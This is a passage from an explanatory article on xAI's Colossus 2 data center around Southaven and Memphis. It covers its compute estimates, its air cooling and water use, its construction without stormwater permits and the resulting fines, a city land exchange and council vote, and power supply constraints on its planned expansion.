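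In late October, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had the computing power of about 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each of the newer processors at the site does the work of about two and a half H100s, so there were roughly 580,000 of them. Musk expected about 1.2 million by the end of the year, ServerNews reports. To reach that target, SpaceXAI would have had to install as many processors in two months as it had in the previous year.

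### Cooling water

Colossus 2 needs little water for its size. Epoch AI lists only air-cooled equipment at the site: chillers, which work like large air conditioners, and long rows of fans that blow outside air over coils. Liquid carries heat from the processors to this equipment and returns in a closed loop, so the company only occasionally has to top it up.

Many other data centers evaporate water to remove heat. If Colossus 2 cooled 1,246 MW of computers entirely by evaporation, it would use about 12 million gallons a day. Air cooling avoids this water use, but its fans and compressors need electricity, which is one reason the site's total demand is much higher than its IT power.

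xAI also planned an $80 million wastewater treatment plant that would let it reuse about 13 million gallons a day and rely less on drinking water, according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Is Turning ‘Colossus’ Data Center Into a 2-Gigawatt AI Behemoth*. That is a planned capacity and says little about how much water Colossus 2 consumes. The power plant also needs water, for injection into its larger temporary turbines.

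### Construction without stormwater permits

Mississippi requires a stormwater permit before large construction projects begin, because rain can wash soil, debris and chemicals from the site into streams. MZX Tech asked MDEQ for the permits in 2026, but at a meeting on July 15 "it became apparent" that the company had already started work. The work affected about 30 acres, according to agency records cited in Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026).

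Inspectors visited the next day. At MACROHARDRR they found no controls around the storm drains. Work there appeared to have begun around the start of 2026, but the property's last construction stormwater permit had expired in 2023. At the city's former police and fire training ground, beside Horn Lake Creek, they found the company had taken no steps to protect the drainage system and was not doing enough to control dust.

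MDEQ issued two notices of violation on August 10, warning of a maximum penalty of $25,000 for each day that construction continued without a permit. In an October 22 filing, SpaceX told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million and that it was negotiating a single agreed order to settle the matter.

The company's estimate equals 244 days at the maximum rate. Those days could be spread over several properties, such as 122 days at each of two sites or about 81 at each of the three sites ServerNews reports. Mississippi Today could not determine how the company had calculated the total, and MDEQ would not say whether it was accurate.

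A fine of $6.1 million would be about 0.03% of the announced $20 billion, so it would give the company very little reason to delay construction. The company almost certainly knew the rule, because MZX Tech had obtained a general construction permit for the power plant site in October 2025. The violations are less serious for public health than the dispute over the turbines, and the inspectors' findings concern missing protections, not measured damage to the creek. But the state had promoted the company's speed as part of its welcome in January, and by July the state's regulator was objecting that work had started too early.

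### The land exchange and the September vote

The training ground is at 8425 Tulane Road, directly across from the power plant. Southaven gave MZX Tech the 51-acre property in exchange for 69 acres along Swinnea Road and $40 million for new city facilities, Strebig reports. "They made an offer the city couldn't really refuse," Alderman Charlie Hoots said. The cash alone comes to about $784,000 for each acre the city gave up.

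On September 1, the mayor and aldermen approved the design of a "data storage warehouse" of roughly 660,000 square feet on the site and agreed to combine two parcels of land for it. The planning commission had backed the plans unanimously. MDEQ's inspectors had found construction already under way there more than six weeks before the September 1 vote.

Hoots was the only alderman to vote against the design. He told Strebig that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished." He was also worried about the extra time the state had given the company to remove its temporary turbines, and he wished Southaven had an ordinance on data centers. The city's industrial zoning allows storage warehouses, a category that includes "data storage" and therefore covers data centers.

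Hoots's complaint about unfinished work was fair in early September, when Minihard was still under construction and so, according to Strebig's list, was MACROHARDRR. Hoots also expressed regret about zoning. Neighboring Olive Branch had passed some of the area's first significant restrictions on data centers on August 18. Its planning director, Venard Asongayi, criticized how Southaven and Memphis classify data centers, because their needs can be very different from those of an ordinary warehouse.

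### Gun Range and Spam

The building on the training ground became known as Gun Range. In late October, after visiting Colossus 2, Musk wrote that Gun Range was on track to operate by the end of November and a second new data center, Spam, in December. Nobody had previously reported the plans for Spam. Harress had asked SpaceXAI, MDEQ and eight Southaven officials to confirm them, but none of them answered.

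xAI will train AI models at Gun Range, in two new single-story buildings, and run finished models for users at Spam, a converted warehouse, according to ServerNews. The two sites bring the company's data centers around Memphis to six. Only MACROHARDRR, Gun Range and Spam are in Mississippi, although Harress attributes all six to the Southaven development.

The November date was very ambitious. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who follow data center construction by satellite, wrote that Minihard took about five months to build and that Gun Range would take about four. Four months from the July inspection would end in mid-November. But they also say they identified the new sites at Colossus 2 on September 14, before any of the data halls had begun to rise. If that includes Gun Range, the company had 77 days to build the data halls, fill them with computers and start them up. It had needed 91 days for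 the first computers at Tulane Road, where the building already existed.

There is no clear evidence that Gun Range opened on time. Epoch AI's newest estimate uses an image from October 28, which is too early to settle the question. Musk's post on November 29 was about the TVA connection. On December 6 he wrote that Colossus 2 would have about double its 1,246 MW "within ~30 days". Winer notes that Musk did not say which buildings would account for the increase. Gun Range could have partly opened in November, but by Musk's account most of the new capacity was still to come.

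Doubling would bring Colossus 2 to about 2.5 GW of IT power by early January 2027, which roughly matches the target of 1.2 million processors. Epoch AI expects much slower growth, to 1,776 MW in the first quarter of 2027. That is up from the 1,531 MW it projected in August but still about 700 MW below Musk's figure.

Electricity may be a bigger obstacle than construction. At October's ratio of total demand to IT power, 2.5 GW of computers would need about 3.4 GW at full load. The temporary turbines, the permanent plant and Musk's new TVA link would provide just under 4 GW if all were available at once, but the permanent turbines are late and the temporary ones must be removed by July 2027. With only the permanent plant and the new link, the site would then be more than 1 GW short. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that SpaceX builds so fast that "the power supply is often identified mid-flight",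 and they expect it to succeed. Success in Southaven would require more turbines, with new permits, or much more power from TVA than its board is known to have approved.
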